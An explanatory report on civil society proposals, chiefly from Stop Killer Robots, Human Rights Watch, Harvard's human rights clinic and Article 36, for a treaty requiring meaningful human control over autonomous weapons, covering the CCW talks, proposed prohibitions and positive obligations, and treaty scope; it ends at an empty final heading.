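# Civil society proposals for a treaty requiring meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

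## Background: the campaign, the law of war and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without a further human decision. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but by the end of 2026 they had not agreed on a treaty. From 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a civil society coalition now called Stop Killer Robots, worked with Human Rights Watch, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and the British organisation Article 36 to turn the slogan "meaningful human control" into proposed elements of a treaty. The phrase means that people have substantive, not merely formal, control over the use of force. Nearly everyone in the debate favours some form of human control, but they disagree about what it requires.

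### From activation to strike

After a person switches on an autonomous weapon, a match between its sensor data and a stored description of a target triggers each strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes this process in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. The sensors may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. The stored description, or target profile, might be the radar signature of one type of military vehicle. The user knows the profile and roughly where the weapon will search, but not which object will match, or exactly when or where.

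A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts a landmine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon because a footstep sets it off, without anyone deciding at that moment to attack. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked. It also excludes AI decision-support systems, which recommend targets to people but do not launch attacks themselves.

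Navies have used one autonomous system, the Phalanx, for more than four decades. It is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft, and it first went to sea on the USS Coral Sea in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact sheet, the Phalanx automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a threat, then assesses whether it has destroyed it. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so a full load lasts about twenty seconds. In automatic mode, sailors do not approve individual bursts. Someone chooses when to turn that mode on, however, and the ICRC notes that a human supervisor can cancel or suspend an attack by defensive guns of this type.

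A loitering munition works much further from its user. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and dives on a target when it finds one. Many models fall outside the definition because an operator picks the target over a video link. The Israeli Harpy meets the definition because it detects and flies into any air-defence radar that starts transmitting in its search area. The person who launches it chooses the kind of target and the area, but not the particular radar.

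The ICRC describes the present use of autonomous weapons as fairly cautious. Militaries mostly use them against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and almost always with a person supervising. It worries that these restraints are weakening as militaries widen the range of targets and build systems for attack as well as defence.

### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds the user of an autonomous weapon just as it binds the user of a rifle. Much of it is set out in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, and four of its rules matter most for autonomous weapons.

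Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker makes this judgement before the attack, so it rests on a forecast rather than on the actual number of deaths.

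Under the rule on precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the attack would break the other rules.

The law also forbids attacks on people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. This applies even if they were lawful targets a few seconds earlier.

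Each of these rules depends on facts that can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle, which can be a military objective while an army uses it to carry soldiers to the front, but not at other times. A soldier with a rifle can check the target before firing, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make the judgment at activation. On the ICRC's reading, the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and the whole period, will be lawful. A commander can plausibly manage that for an hour over a patch of open sea, but it is hard to see how one could for a week over a city. States disagree about how much of this the existing rules already settle, and that disagreement recurs in most of the diplomacy.

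### The CCW and its consensus rule

The main forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty for banning or restricting weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the main text contains only general provisions, while five protocols set the rules on particular weapons: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another protocol. That made the CCW an obvious place to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, especially since its parties had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone used them in war.

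UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* records that the parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems, the CCW's term.) The Group has discussed the subject since 2017. Every party to the convention belongs to it, and UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts* lists other states, international organisations, civil society and academia among those who may attend. Campaigners can therefore attend the meetings, where they usually get to speak. They have no vote, and the states do not vote either.

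The CCW works by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion quoted in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A single government can therefore block a proposal that all the others support, or even stop a meeting. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda. Its delegates could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine. The Group spent two of its five days on procedure and the other three in informal closed sessions. Human Rights Watch had reason to emphasize such episodes because it was arguing for taking the issue to another forum, but later events support its complaint. In November 2026 the convention's 128 parties again failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*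 (2026).

There is still a case for consensus, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the states that object in Geneva include some of those most able to build these weapons. A majority could outvote the United States and Russia in another forum, but it could not make them sign. The Campaign has responded that a ban creates stigma, which influences even states that don't join.

### The organisations and the drafters

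Non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 to seek a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, according to UNA-UK (2018), one of its members. In August 2019 the Campaign told a consultation in Geneva that it had 113 member organisations in 57 countries, nearly twice as many as a year before (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019). Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign, and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch delivered its statements to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

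Bonnie Docherty did much of the legal drafting. She was both a senior researcher in the Arms Division of Human Rights Watch and a lecturer and associate director at Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, according to a note in her paper *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty*. Law students work at the Clinic under staff like her, and the Clinic's *Clinic, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Propose Elements of a New Treaty* (2020) credits six of them with research, analysis and writing for the treaty papers. When Human Rights Watch, the Clinic and the Campaign all endorse a text, their endorsements are therefore less independent than they seem.

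Article 36 is a separate, much smaller group named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. Richard Moyes, one of the group's founders, is its main writer on autonomous weapons. The ICRC has its own standing under the Geneva Conventions and makes its own recommendations to states.

### Two kinds of legal duty

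The treaty elements combine two kinds of rule. A prohibition, or negative obligation, is a legal duty not to do something, such as a landlord's duty not to enter a flat without notice. A positive obligation is a legal duty to do or ensure something, such as the landlord's duty to keep the heating working. A landlord who does nothing all winter complies with the prohibition but breaches the duty to maintain the heating.

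International law contains both prohibitions and positive obligations. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to CCW delegates by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), cites the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires states to "prevent, reduce and control pollution of the marine environment". To meet that duty, a government must pass laws, monitor compliance and enforce them, as well as avoid polluting the sea itself. The CCW's protocols also impose both kinds of duty, prohibiting parties from using blinding lasers and requiring them to help clear unexploded shells after a war.

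Positive obligations are harder to police than prohibitions. Whether an army used a blinding laser is, at least in principle, a yes-or-no question, but judging whether a government did enough to control pollution requires a written standard.

### The position in early 2019

Article 36 brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Human Rights Watch and IHRC counted at least nine states that referred to human control in some form at the CCW's 2014 meeting, and at least 27 in 2015. Governments soon noticed that the phrase's meaning was unclear. The Czech Republic agreed with the principle but said that the challenge was to establish what the phrase "would entail", and Japan asked for in-depth discussion. The United States and Israel preferred "appropriate human judgment", and Israel considered that its design, testing and deployment procedures already ensured such judgment.

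In March 2019, five years into the talks, Wareham read out the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Options for Future Work*, which called for a binding treaty to prohibit weapons that can select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". The treaty would ban their development, production and use, and establish the principle that states should maintain such control. The Campaign ruled out political declarations, codes of conduct and collections of military best practice as substitutes. Wareham added that if the CCW could not agree to negotiate by the end of that year, it was "time to look elsewhere".

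The statement gave nine reasons for a treaty. Several concerned the weapons themselves: the risk of an arms race, the moral objection to machines without empathy or judgment, and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for unlawful harm. Others concerned weaknesses in the law. The Campaign said that only about 30 states carried out the weapons reviews required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, and that reviewers worked to varying standards and never published the results. It also preferred an absolute ban to detailed regulation on practical grounds, since a simple rule would leave enforcers with fewer individual cases to decide.

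That last argument fails because the March text still requires case-by-case determinations of whether control is "meaningful". A government that wanted to join in good faith would need to know whether it could keep its Phalanx guns and Harpy munitions. A sailor turns the Phalanx on, watches it and can stop it, but has only seconds to judge. Whoever launches a Harpy chooses the type of target and the search area in advance, but not the particular radar it attacks. One lawyer could find meaningful control in both cases and another in neither, and the March text provides no way to decide between them.

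The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without meaningful human control, and it kept this definition in its *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). The definition made the proposal circular, since a ban on fully autonomous weapons was simply a ban on weapons without meaningful human control. One of the Campaign's nine reasons for a treaty was that it would help states agree on the legal definition. Negotiators often settle definitions late, but in the meantime defence ministries had no definition they could apply.

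The precedents that the Campaign cited were also easier cases. An inspector can more or less recognise biological and chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Human control, however, depends on the weapon, the people using it and where they use it. Control over the same Phalanx gun might be good in mid-ocean and very poor beside a busy airport.

A ban on a class of weapons also does not fully ensure meaningful human control, although Human Rights Watch and the Clinic wrote in 2016 that a call for a pre-emptive ban "amounts to a requirement of meaningful human control over the use of weapons". A crew can have a lawful weapon that people are able to control, but not understand it, or leave it running overnight in a place where civilians have started to return. To cover such cases, a treaty needs a positive obligation to maintain human control when weapons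 are used.

The Campaign's request had changed since March. Speaking in Geneva in August, Wareham complained that CCW texts were gradually replacing "human control" with weaker expressions such as "human judgment" and "human element". She defended "control" as the stronger term because it covers both judgment and actions. She still called a ban treaty imperative, but added that enshrining the principle "requires both prohibitions and positive obligations". Docherty's team at Harvard was by then working with the Campaign on what those obligations might be, and published its first answer in November 2019.

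## The three-part structure proposed in November 2019

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* in November 2019. Docherty, its author, described what the treaty should contain and left the wording to negotiators. In the same month, Article 36 released *Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a three-page policy note by Richard Moyes with a similar outline. The two are similar partly because Docherty drew on Moyes, whom she cites for the range of weapons the treaty should cover and for the idea of banning those that target people.

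| | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Systems that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor inputs | Systems that apply force on the basis of sensor data, where no person evaluates the data or sets the time and place |
| General obligation | Maintain meaningful human control over the use of force | None |
| Ban on uncontrollable systems | Systems that by their nature lack meaningful human control | Systems too complex for people to control meaningfully |
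| Ban on systems that target people | The treaty "could" include one | Yes |
| Duties for all other systems | Use them only with meaningful human control | Understand them, and control where and for how long they operate |
| Setting | War and policing | War |

Moyes wanted governments to agree on a structure before they argued about terms, so he gave them twelve points to consider. Five are questions about whether something would be acceptable, such as a weapon whose target characteristics can change after activation without a person certifying the change. The other seven are assertions to accept or reject, for example that users should set the number of strikes a weapon can make in one attack. Some states consider existing law sufficient, and Moyes invited them to work out what answers they would reach under it. If two of them reached different answers, this would show that the law is less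 settled than they believed.

### The three obligations

The Campaign's general obligation would require states to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The prohibitions and positive obligations would apply that duty to weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor data. A government that joined the treaty would have to check whether people could ever control each of its weapons.

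States could not develop, produce or use weapons whose design ruled out control. The Campaign's example is a system too complex for its users to understand, perhaps because it applies force on the basis of machine learning or lets critical settings change without human authorisation. The Campaign added that the treaty "could also" ban weapons that select people as targets, regardless of how well their operators control them. Article 36 already supported that ban outright.

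Every other weapon in the category would remain lawful, subject to positive obligations. The treaty might require operators to understand a weapon before they activate it, set minimum standards for predictability and reliability, or confine the weapon to a certain period or area. These duties would also cover the careless use of a lawful weapon, which the Campaign's March request did not.

In March the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had praised the simplicity of an absolute ban. It was now asking for a ban and a set of positive obligations, and some supporters might have worried that the obligations would dilute the ban. The Campaign replied in a February 2020 paper of frequently asked questions that the obligations create no exceptions for banned weapons, but apply to other weapons, which armies can still use in unacceptable ways.

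### Ten components of control

Docherty drew on diplomatic discussions and published work to break meaningful human control into ten components, which she sorted into three groups.

The decision-making components concern the operator, who should have:

- an understanding of the operational environment
- an understanding of how the weapon functions, including what it might identify as a target
- enough time to deliberate

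With these, a person can judge whether an attack would be legal and ethical.

The technological components are features of the weapon:

- predictability and reliability
- the ability to relay relevant information to the operator
- the ability of a person to intervene after activation

Predictability means that the weapon operates as people expect, and reliability means that it performs consistently. A sensor that misidentified every tractor as a tank would be consistent, but it would surprise a user who did not know about the flaw. The other two features allow an operator to call off an attack if civilians enter the area or enemy soldiers surrender.

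The operational components limit the circumstances of use:

- the time between a person's legal assessment and the weapon's application of force
- how long the weapon operates
- the nature and size of the area in which it operates
- the types of target it may attack, such as people or objects

According to the Campaign's FAQ, such limits make it less likely that what the operator knew at activation will be out of date when the weapon strikes.

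The Campaign's list does not include the number of strikes, which was among Moyes's twelve points. In her June 2020 chapter on the treaty, Docherty acknowledged that the list might not be exhaustive.

### Why the general obligation governs conduct

The general obligation applies to people's use of force rather than to a type of machine. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots argued that drafters would therefore not need to predict how technology will develop. A rule written around the sensors and software of 2019 could miss a weapon invented in 2035, but the general obligation would still apply because using that weapon would involve force.

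The wording also covers policing. International humanitarian law governs armed conflict, so a treaty that regulated only "attacks" in the military sense would not apply to an armed drone that police flew over a demonstration. Human rights law applies there, and it is stricter. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) explains that it allows killing only when necessary, proportionate and a last resort. A soldier may generally fire on an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat, but a police officer may not do the same to a suspect. Control that is enough in battle might therefore be far too little in policing, and the Campaign accepted that the treaty might need to reflect the difference.

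Docherty also meant the general obligation to guide the reading of the rest of the treaty and to close loopholes in the more specific rules. Suppose software picks targets and an officer approves each one within seconds, looking only at the software's recommendation. This is an AI decision-support system, because a person makes a decision before every strike. The bans and positive obligations do not apply, since they cover only weapons that select and engage targets themselves. The general obligation might apply, because the officer's control is a formality. Similarly, Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) cites reports of Israeli decision-support systems in Gaza as an example of the erosion of meaningful human control, while accepting that they are not autonomous weapons.

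The 2019 text leaves unclear whether the general obligation extends that far. The Campaign also wrote that the treaty as a whole should apply to weapons that select targets from sensor inputs. If the general obligation covers only those weapons, it adds little, because the positive obligations already require states to keep every permitted weapon of that kind under meaningful human control. If it covers more, it could apply to an artillery crew that fires at coordinates a computer has suggested. That would close the loophole but take the treaty well beyond the subject of the Geneva talks.

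Article 36 did not need a general obligation because it started from a very broad category of weapons. Moyes took every system that applies force on the basis of sensor data without a person setting the time and place, removed the ones he wanted to ban, and attached duties to the rest. He justified those duties by the uncertainty that all such weapons involve. Limits on area and duration reduce uncertainty about when and where force will occur, while a proper understanding of the weapon reduces uncertainty about what will trigger it. A government lawyer would find this easier to apply than an overarching duty. Its weakness is that an officer who approves a computer's targets without thinking falls outside the category, so nothing in Moyes's outline would apply.

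### Is the standard too vague to be law?

The Campaign's list gives governments ten components to examine when they assess human control, but it does not specify how much control is enough. The Campaign wrote that none of the components is "independently sufficient". It did not say that any is necessary, only that further analysis could help determine which ones a treaty should make prerequisites. Even if a weapon did well on nine of the ten, a government could not tell from the text whether it was lawful. In June 2020, Docherty wrote more firmly that a treaty should incorporate "such components as prerequisites", but she still set no minimum level for any of them.

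The proposal's effect depends heavily on how the components combine. If each one is a requirement, the Phalanx gun probably fails, since nobody has time to deliberate about an incoming missile, and the drafters cannot have intended that. In the FAQ, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots judged that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". It pointed out that they operate within tight parameters in relatively controlled environments, target munitions instead of people, and let a person override them.

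Strength in some components can make up for weakness in others. This is a sensible way to think about missile defence, but it leaves room for abuse unless the treaty limits the trade-offs. A defence ministry could argue that a small search area makes up for operators who do not understand the software. The 2019 paper gives this argument some support, because the Campaign wrote that limits on time and area could apply "in addition, or alternatively" to standards for understanding and predictability.

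Sympathetic experts have made the same complaint. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, observed in a submission that the United Nations published in 2024 that most people now accept the need for human control but disagree about what it means, what it looks like in practice and how much is enough. The Centre considered this one of the biggest obstacles to effective regulation. It also warned that people tend to hand over mental and moral work to highly autonomous machines, especially when stressed and short of time. A military could therefore keep a person in place whose control was only nominal.

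The Campaign replies in the FAQ that law often relies on standards of this kind. Under command responsibility, a court can convict a commander for crimes by subordinates under the commander's "effective command and control". A state's responsibility for an armed group's acts often depends on whether the state had "effective control" or "overall control" of the group. Governments also use "meaningful" itself as a standard, as in Canada's principles for consulting Indigenous peoples. The Campaign expected court judgments, legal commentaries and government positions to clarify the term over time.

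This is a good answer to the objection that a vague standard cannot be law. The law of armed conflict already forbids "excessive" harm to civilians and requires "feasible" precautions, and armies train soldiers in both. It is less convincing as an account of how the standard would become clear. After the event, a court can use evidence of what happened to decide whether a commander had effective control, but a weapons engineer would have to decide whether a design allows meaningful control years before anyone fires the weapon. Few cases would reach a court, and the Campaign itself had complained that states never publish their weapons reviews. International courts have also disagreed about when to apply "effective control" and when to apply "overall control".

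The Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) notes that states negotiating the cluster munitions treaty left the definition until the end. The Institute, a non-profit that works on the governance of emerging technology, thinks some governments insist on definitions because they do not want a treaty. That may well be true, and it is a reason to start negotiating before agreeing on a definition, but the engineer will still need one once the treaty is in force.

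The objection therefore holds for the 2019 text, but not for the whole approach. A broad general obligation can work if the positive obligations under it are specific, just as a general duty to drive safely works alongside speed limits. In 2019 the Campaign left both kinds of obligation open, saying that states could negotiate the exact terms using the components as a starting point.

### The case for "meaningful" and for "control"

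The drafters also had to defend the phrase "meaningful human control" against the American and Israeli preference for "appropriate" human "judgment". In the FAQ, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots developed Wareham's argument that control covers actions as well as judgment. For example, an officer might launch a loitering munition against enemy radars after careful thought, and a day later a market might open beside one of them. The officer has exercised judgment, but control would also require some way of preventing an unlawful strike, such as a short time limit or the ability to call the weapon back.

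The Campaign rejected the term "intervention" because it suggests that people can interfere with events without directing them. It cited the International Court of Justice, which found in 1986 that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by financing rebels there, although the money did not give it effective control over what the rebels did.

The Campaign justified the word "meaningful" with an argument that Article 36 had made in 2016. On this argument, "appropriate" depends on the context, "effective" and "sufficient" depend on the outcome, and "meaningful" is general and based on principle. "Meaningful" also suggests human significance rather than a bureaucratic or technical procedure. The word rules out minimal compliance as well, since the Campaign wrote that merely flipping a switch to turn a weapon on would not be enough.

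The case for "control" is much stronger than the case for "meaningful". The Campaign's own components, such as the size of the search area, also depend on context. The main problem with "appropriate" is that each military could decide for itself what the word means, and the same is true of "meaningful" until a treaty defines it. By September 2026 the states in Geneva had reached a compromise between "control" and "judgment". Their expert group's final report affirmed that both human control and human judgment are necessary for compliance with international law, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

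### How the campaigners revised the structure

The three-part structure lasted for at least two years. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), a guide for policymakers, still has the general obligation as the treaty's first element and divides control into decision-making, technological and operational components. The main change is to the proposed ban on weapons that target people. The Campaign's FAQ had dropped "could" from the ban's wording, Docherty had restored the word four months later, and the 2021 guide removed it for good.

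The general obligation then faded from the campaign's summaries. In its 2024 submission, Stop Killer Robots called meaningful human control a "core purpose" of the treaty and divided the rules into prohibitions and positive obligations. Its April 2025 brief keeps this division, with bans on systems that target people or do not allow meaningful human control, and positive obligations for everything else. The coalition's current policy page, *Our policies*, presents control over the use of force as the goal of these prohibitions and regulations.

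These documents are short, and the coalition may have been saving space, but the difference would matter in a treaty. Lawyers interpret a treaty in the light of its purpose, so a statement of purpose could guide the reading of the other rules, as Docherty wanted. But a state cannot breach a purpose as it can an obligation. If neither the bans nor the positive obligations covered a new kind of weapon, no other rule would apply to it. Docherty seems comfortable with two parts as a basis for negotiation. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) records that in September 2026 she told the expert group in Geneva that its draft, with its structure of prohibitions and regulations, was a valuable framework.

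As the general obligation receded, the campaigners became clearer about what control requires. In the 2024 submission, Stop Killer Robots wrote that a person must be able to make a moral and legal judgement about the effects of an attack, and must bear responsibility for them. The user should be able to anticipate those effects beforehand and explain them afterwards. To make that possible, the coalition listed four requirements, "among other requirements":

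- The user has a sufficient functional understanding of the system.
- The system is predictable and reliable.
- The user sufficiently understands the context and how the system will function in it.
- The user can limit the system's operation in time and space.

The treaty should ban any system whose design or environment prevents a user from meeting these requirements. This largely answers the vagueness objection, because a weapon that fails any one of the requirements would now be unlawful. But the list is shorter, with only four requirements, and it leaves out time to deliberate and the ability to intervene after activation, which were both on the 2019 list.

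Article 36 made a similar change in *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), which recommends a short treaty with a ban on targeting people and three main positive obligations. Users would have to sufficiently understand the system, evaluate the context, and limit how long and over what area the system operates. The treaty would also ban any system that people cannot use in line with those obligations. In 2019 Moyes had named target profiles built by machine learning as a possible reason for a ban. Five years later, Article 36 preferred to agree on the rules first and then test technologies against them. If an army used machine learning to build a target profile of an enemy tank, reviewers would ask how that particular system works and whether its users can understand it well enough.

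The proposal replaces "meaningful" with "sufficiently", which is also vague but comes with a standard. Article 36 wrote that limits on time and area must be tight enough for users to "meaningfully apply existing legal rules". Commanders can use this standard because it is close to the test that the ICRC already finds in existing law. But a sceptical government can also use it to argue that existing law is enough. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warns that, as the Geneva talks focus increasingly on compliance with international law, states risk downplaying the broader importance of meaningful human control.

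### The Future of Life Institute's alternative

The Future of Life Institute, which supports a treaty, has reached a similar structure from a different starting point. *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020) described an outright ban as the ideal outcome. Jones defined an autonomous weapon as one that operates without meaningful human control, so missile defences and other systems that keep people in control fell outside the category and needed no second tier of rules. Jones was also more worried about security than the Campaign's drafters, and argued that large numbers of cheap armed drones could become a new kind of weapon of mass destruction. If states would not agree to a ban, the Institute was willing to work on weapons reviews and political declarations in the meantime. The Campaign had rejected political declarations as a substitute for a treaty.

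By 2024 the Institute had moved to a two-tier approach based on the Red Cross's recommendations. Its submission to the United Nations proposed bans on anti-personnel systems and on "unpredictable" ones, where the Campaign would ban systems that do not allow meaningful human control. The Institute does not seem to attach much importance to the distinction, since its guide for diplomats, published a few months later, uses the Campaign's wording. The distinction could still affect what a treaty bans. Engineers can test a weapon's predictability on a range, but control also depends on who uses the weapon and where. A munition that dependably attacked every radar in a country for a month, with no way to shorten its search, would be predictable in one sense and still beyond anyone's control. The Campaign's rule would ban it as a type, but the Institute's submission might not, in which case the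 limits on time and place would have to prevent its use.

The Institute's positive obligations are more concrete than the Campaign's in two respects. They would limit the number of engagements, as Moyes had suggested in 2019, and they would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. This would rule out a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed. The Campaign's 2019 list includes types of target among the things a treaty could restrict, but without specifying which types.

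## Which weapons the treaty would cover

A duty to understand a weapon or limit its search area has no effect if the treaty does not cover the weapon. In its November 2019 outline, Article 36 set the treaty's scope with three conditions, all of which a weapon must meet:

- It applies force on the basis of sensor data.
- No person evaluates that data before the strike.
- No person sets the exact time and place of the strike.

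The treaty would cover weapons whose users specify a kind of object, and which strike when and where their sensors find a match. It would not cover ordinary artillery. A computer may aim the gun, and the intelligence behind the coordinates may be wrong, but someone has decided that a shell should land in a particular place at a particular time. In Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020), Moyes describes this as applying force to a "where and when". The weapons the treaty would cover apply force to a "what".

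Moyes calls the sequence inside such a weapon the "sensor-analysis-force process". Sensors collect data about the surroundings, a machine analyses it, and the weapon fires if the data meets certain conditions. The three steps can happen in separate machines. A radar on a hill, a computer in a lorry and a launcher in a field could form one system, as long as nobody intervenes between the radar reading and the launch.

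### From sensor reading to strike

A weapon's target profile is the set of conditions under which it fires. Designers have to define these conditions by things its sensors can measure, such as weight for many landmines or sound for certain torpedoes.

A target profile only approximates what the user wants to hit. An army lays anti-personnel mines to stop enemy soldiers, but in Article 36's example the mine explodes under anything heavier than 10 kilograms, including children and goats. An anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kilograms, so someone on foot will not normally set it off, but a farmer's tractor will.

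Suppose an army wants to stop some tanks and has a munition that uses engine heat as a proxy for armoured vehicles. A commander picks a stretch of road and launches the munition, which scans the road with an infrared sensor. Software compares each warm patch with a stored profile, and the munition fires at the first match without anyone checking it beforehand. If the profile describes vehicle engines in general, a bus matches as well as a tank does. With three tanks and nine civilian lorries on the road, all equally likely to be found first, the chance of hitting a tank is one in four.

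A narrower profile would spare more lorries, but it might miss a tank whose engine had cooled. Whichever profile the designers choose, the commander needs to know what else fits it. Moyes thinks it would be "wholly unsatisfactory" for a commander who had destroyed civilian vehicles to plead that they did not know the weapon would attack such vehicles.

Some participants in the Geneva talks have suggested adding a second profile that describes what the weapon should not attack. The weapon might hold fire, for example, if it recognised the markings on an ambulance. Article 36 is wary of this idea because the law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. With a second profile, civilian people and objects would be safe only if they matched it, and many vehicles that serve as ambulances do not look like the standard kind. Commanders might also come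 to rely on the profile and use the weapon in places they would otherwise have avoided.

Moyes is less concerned about a ship's missile-defence system that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because the setting is controlled and there are few ways for an aircraft to appear. As a safeguard, he suggests that commanders estimate civilian harm as if the filter did not exist. This would sometimes make them ignore a real reduction in risk, but it would prevent them from using an unproven filter to justify an attack.

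### Five weapons tested against the rule

| Weapon | Does sensor data trigger the strike? | Does a person evaluate the data first? | Does a person set the time and place? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | No, the pilot does | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Yes | No | Place only | Yes |
| Missile-defence gun in automatic mode | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Yes | No | No | Yes |
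| Drone that homes in on a target its operator has picked | No, it only steers the drone | Yes | Yes, nearly | No |

A soldier who buries a landmine knows exactly where it will explode, but not when or what will set it off. Article 36 lists landmines among the weapons it means to cover, so the "time and place" rule must keep a weapon in scope unless a person sets both.

Drones with terminal guidance are harder to classify. An operator sees a military lorry on a video link and marks it, and the drone's software tracks the lorry and flies the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the link. A person has chosen that lorry, so the drone is outside the treaty's scope. But if the operator expects to lose the link and instead tells the drone to attack any armoured vehicle it recognises beyond the next ridge, the drone meets all three conditions, although its airframe, camera and warhead are the same.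 An inspector who examined the drone could not tell how an army meant to use it.

Missiles that lock on after launch are a borderline case. The United States has argued that operators generally fire such a missile when they expect it to find the target they have in mind. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, accepts that such a missile does not select its target, but observes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that it comes closer to an autonomous weapon if its user lets it acquire any member of a class of targets within a search area. Sari's clearest example of a weapon that does select targets is the Harpy, which compares the radar emissions it detects with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a radar whose emissions match.

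### Why the drafters chose a wide scope

Some governments wanted the talks to cover much less. They argued that only "autonomous" weapons needed attention, not "automatic" ones, which they considered more predictable. Germany proposed limiting the definition to systems that evaluate a changing situation without predefined goals and reason about how to proceed. Article 36 interpreted this to mean weapons that create their own target profiles.

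Moyes also wanted to ban weapons whose profiles can change during use, but he objected to a treaty that covered only those weapons. It would leave out nearly every weapon that armies already have, including a Harpy left circling over a city. He also thought that a narrow focus on futuristic weapons could shield existing ones from criticism, and that it would be hard to reason about future weapons without studying existing ones.

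The wide scope also has a practical advantage, because states can agree on it without first settling what autonomy is, according to Moyes (2019) in *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems*. Engineers could argue indefinitely about whether a missile is predictable enough to count as automatic, but whether anyone looked at the sensor data before it struck is closer to a question of fact. The rule would also not affect civilian technology such as delivery drones, which have no target profile.

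Graded rules also make it easier for a government to admit that the treaty covers one of its weapons. If the treaty simply banned "killer robots", a navy that accepted the label for its Phalanx guns would have to scrap them. Under Article 36's structure, it could keep them but would have to make sure that its crews understood them and controlled where and for how long they operated. The Campaign's early definition covered only weapons without meaningful human control, so it had no category for weapons that would be regulated but allowed.

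The main drawback of a wide scope is that the treaty would apply to many weapons already in service. Besides landmines and missile-defence guns, Article 36 lists naval mines, certain guided missiles and anti-armour munitions that use sensors. More than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted the Phalanx alone, by Sari's count. Moyes recognised that some states were probably wary of a wide scope for this reason.

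For a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, the extra duties might be little more than training and paperwork. Other weapons could face real restrictions. Moyes suggested a rule that would prohibit a weapon from operating where military and civilian objects are mixed if its target profile fits both. He noted that systems already in use might confuse the two, and that the states concerned had not explained how they interpret the law. Mines would come under two sets of rules, because a CCW protocol already requires armies to fence and monitor some minefields.

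Moyes answers that the hazard comes from how these weapons work, not from how new they are. That is a good reason to start with a wide category, but the more weapons a treaty covers, the more reason their owners have to weaken its duties. Negotiators could exempt particular systems, most obviously mines, because they already have their own treaties. Exempting everything now in service would be much worse, since armies could keep upgrading the software of exempt weapons.

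### What governments adopted in September 2026

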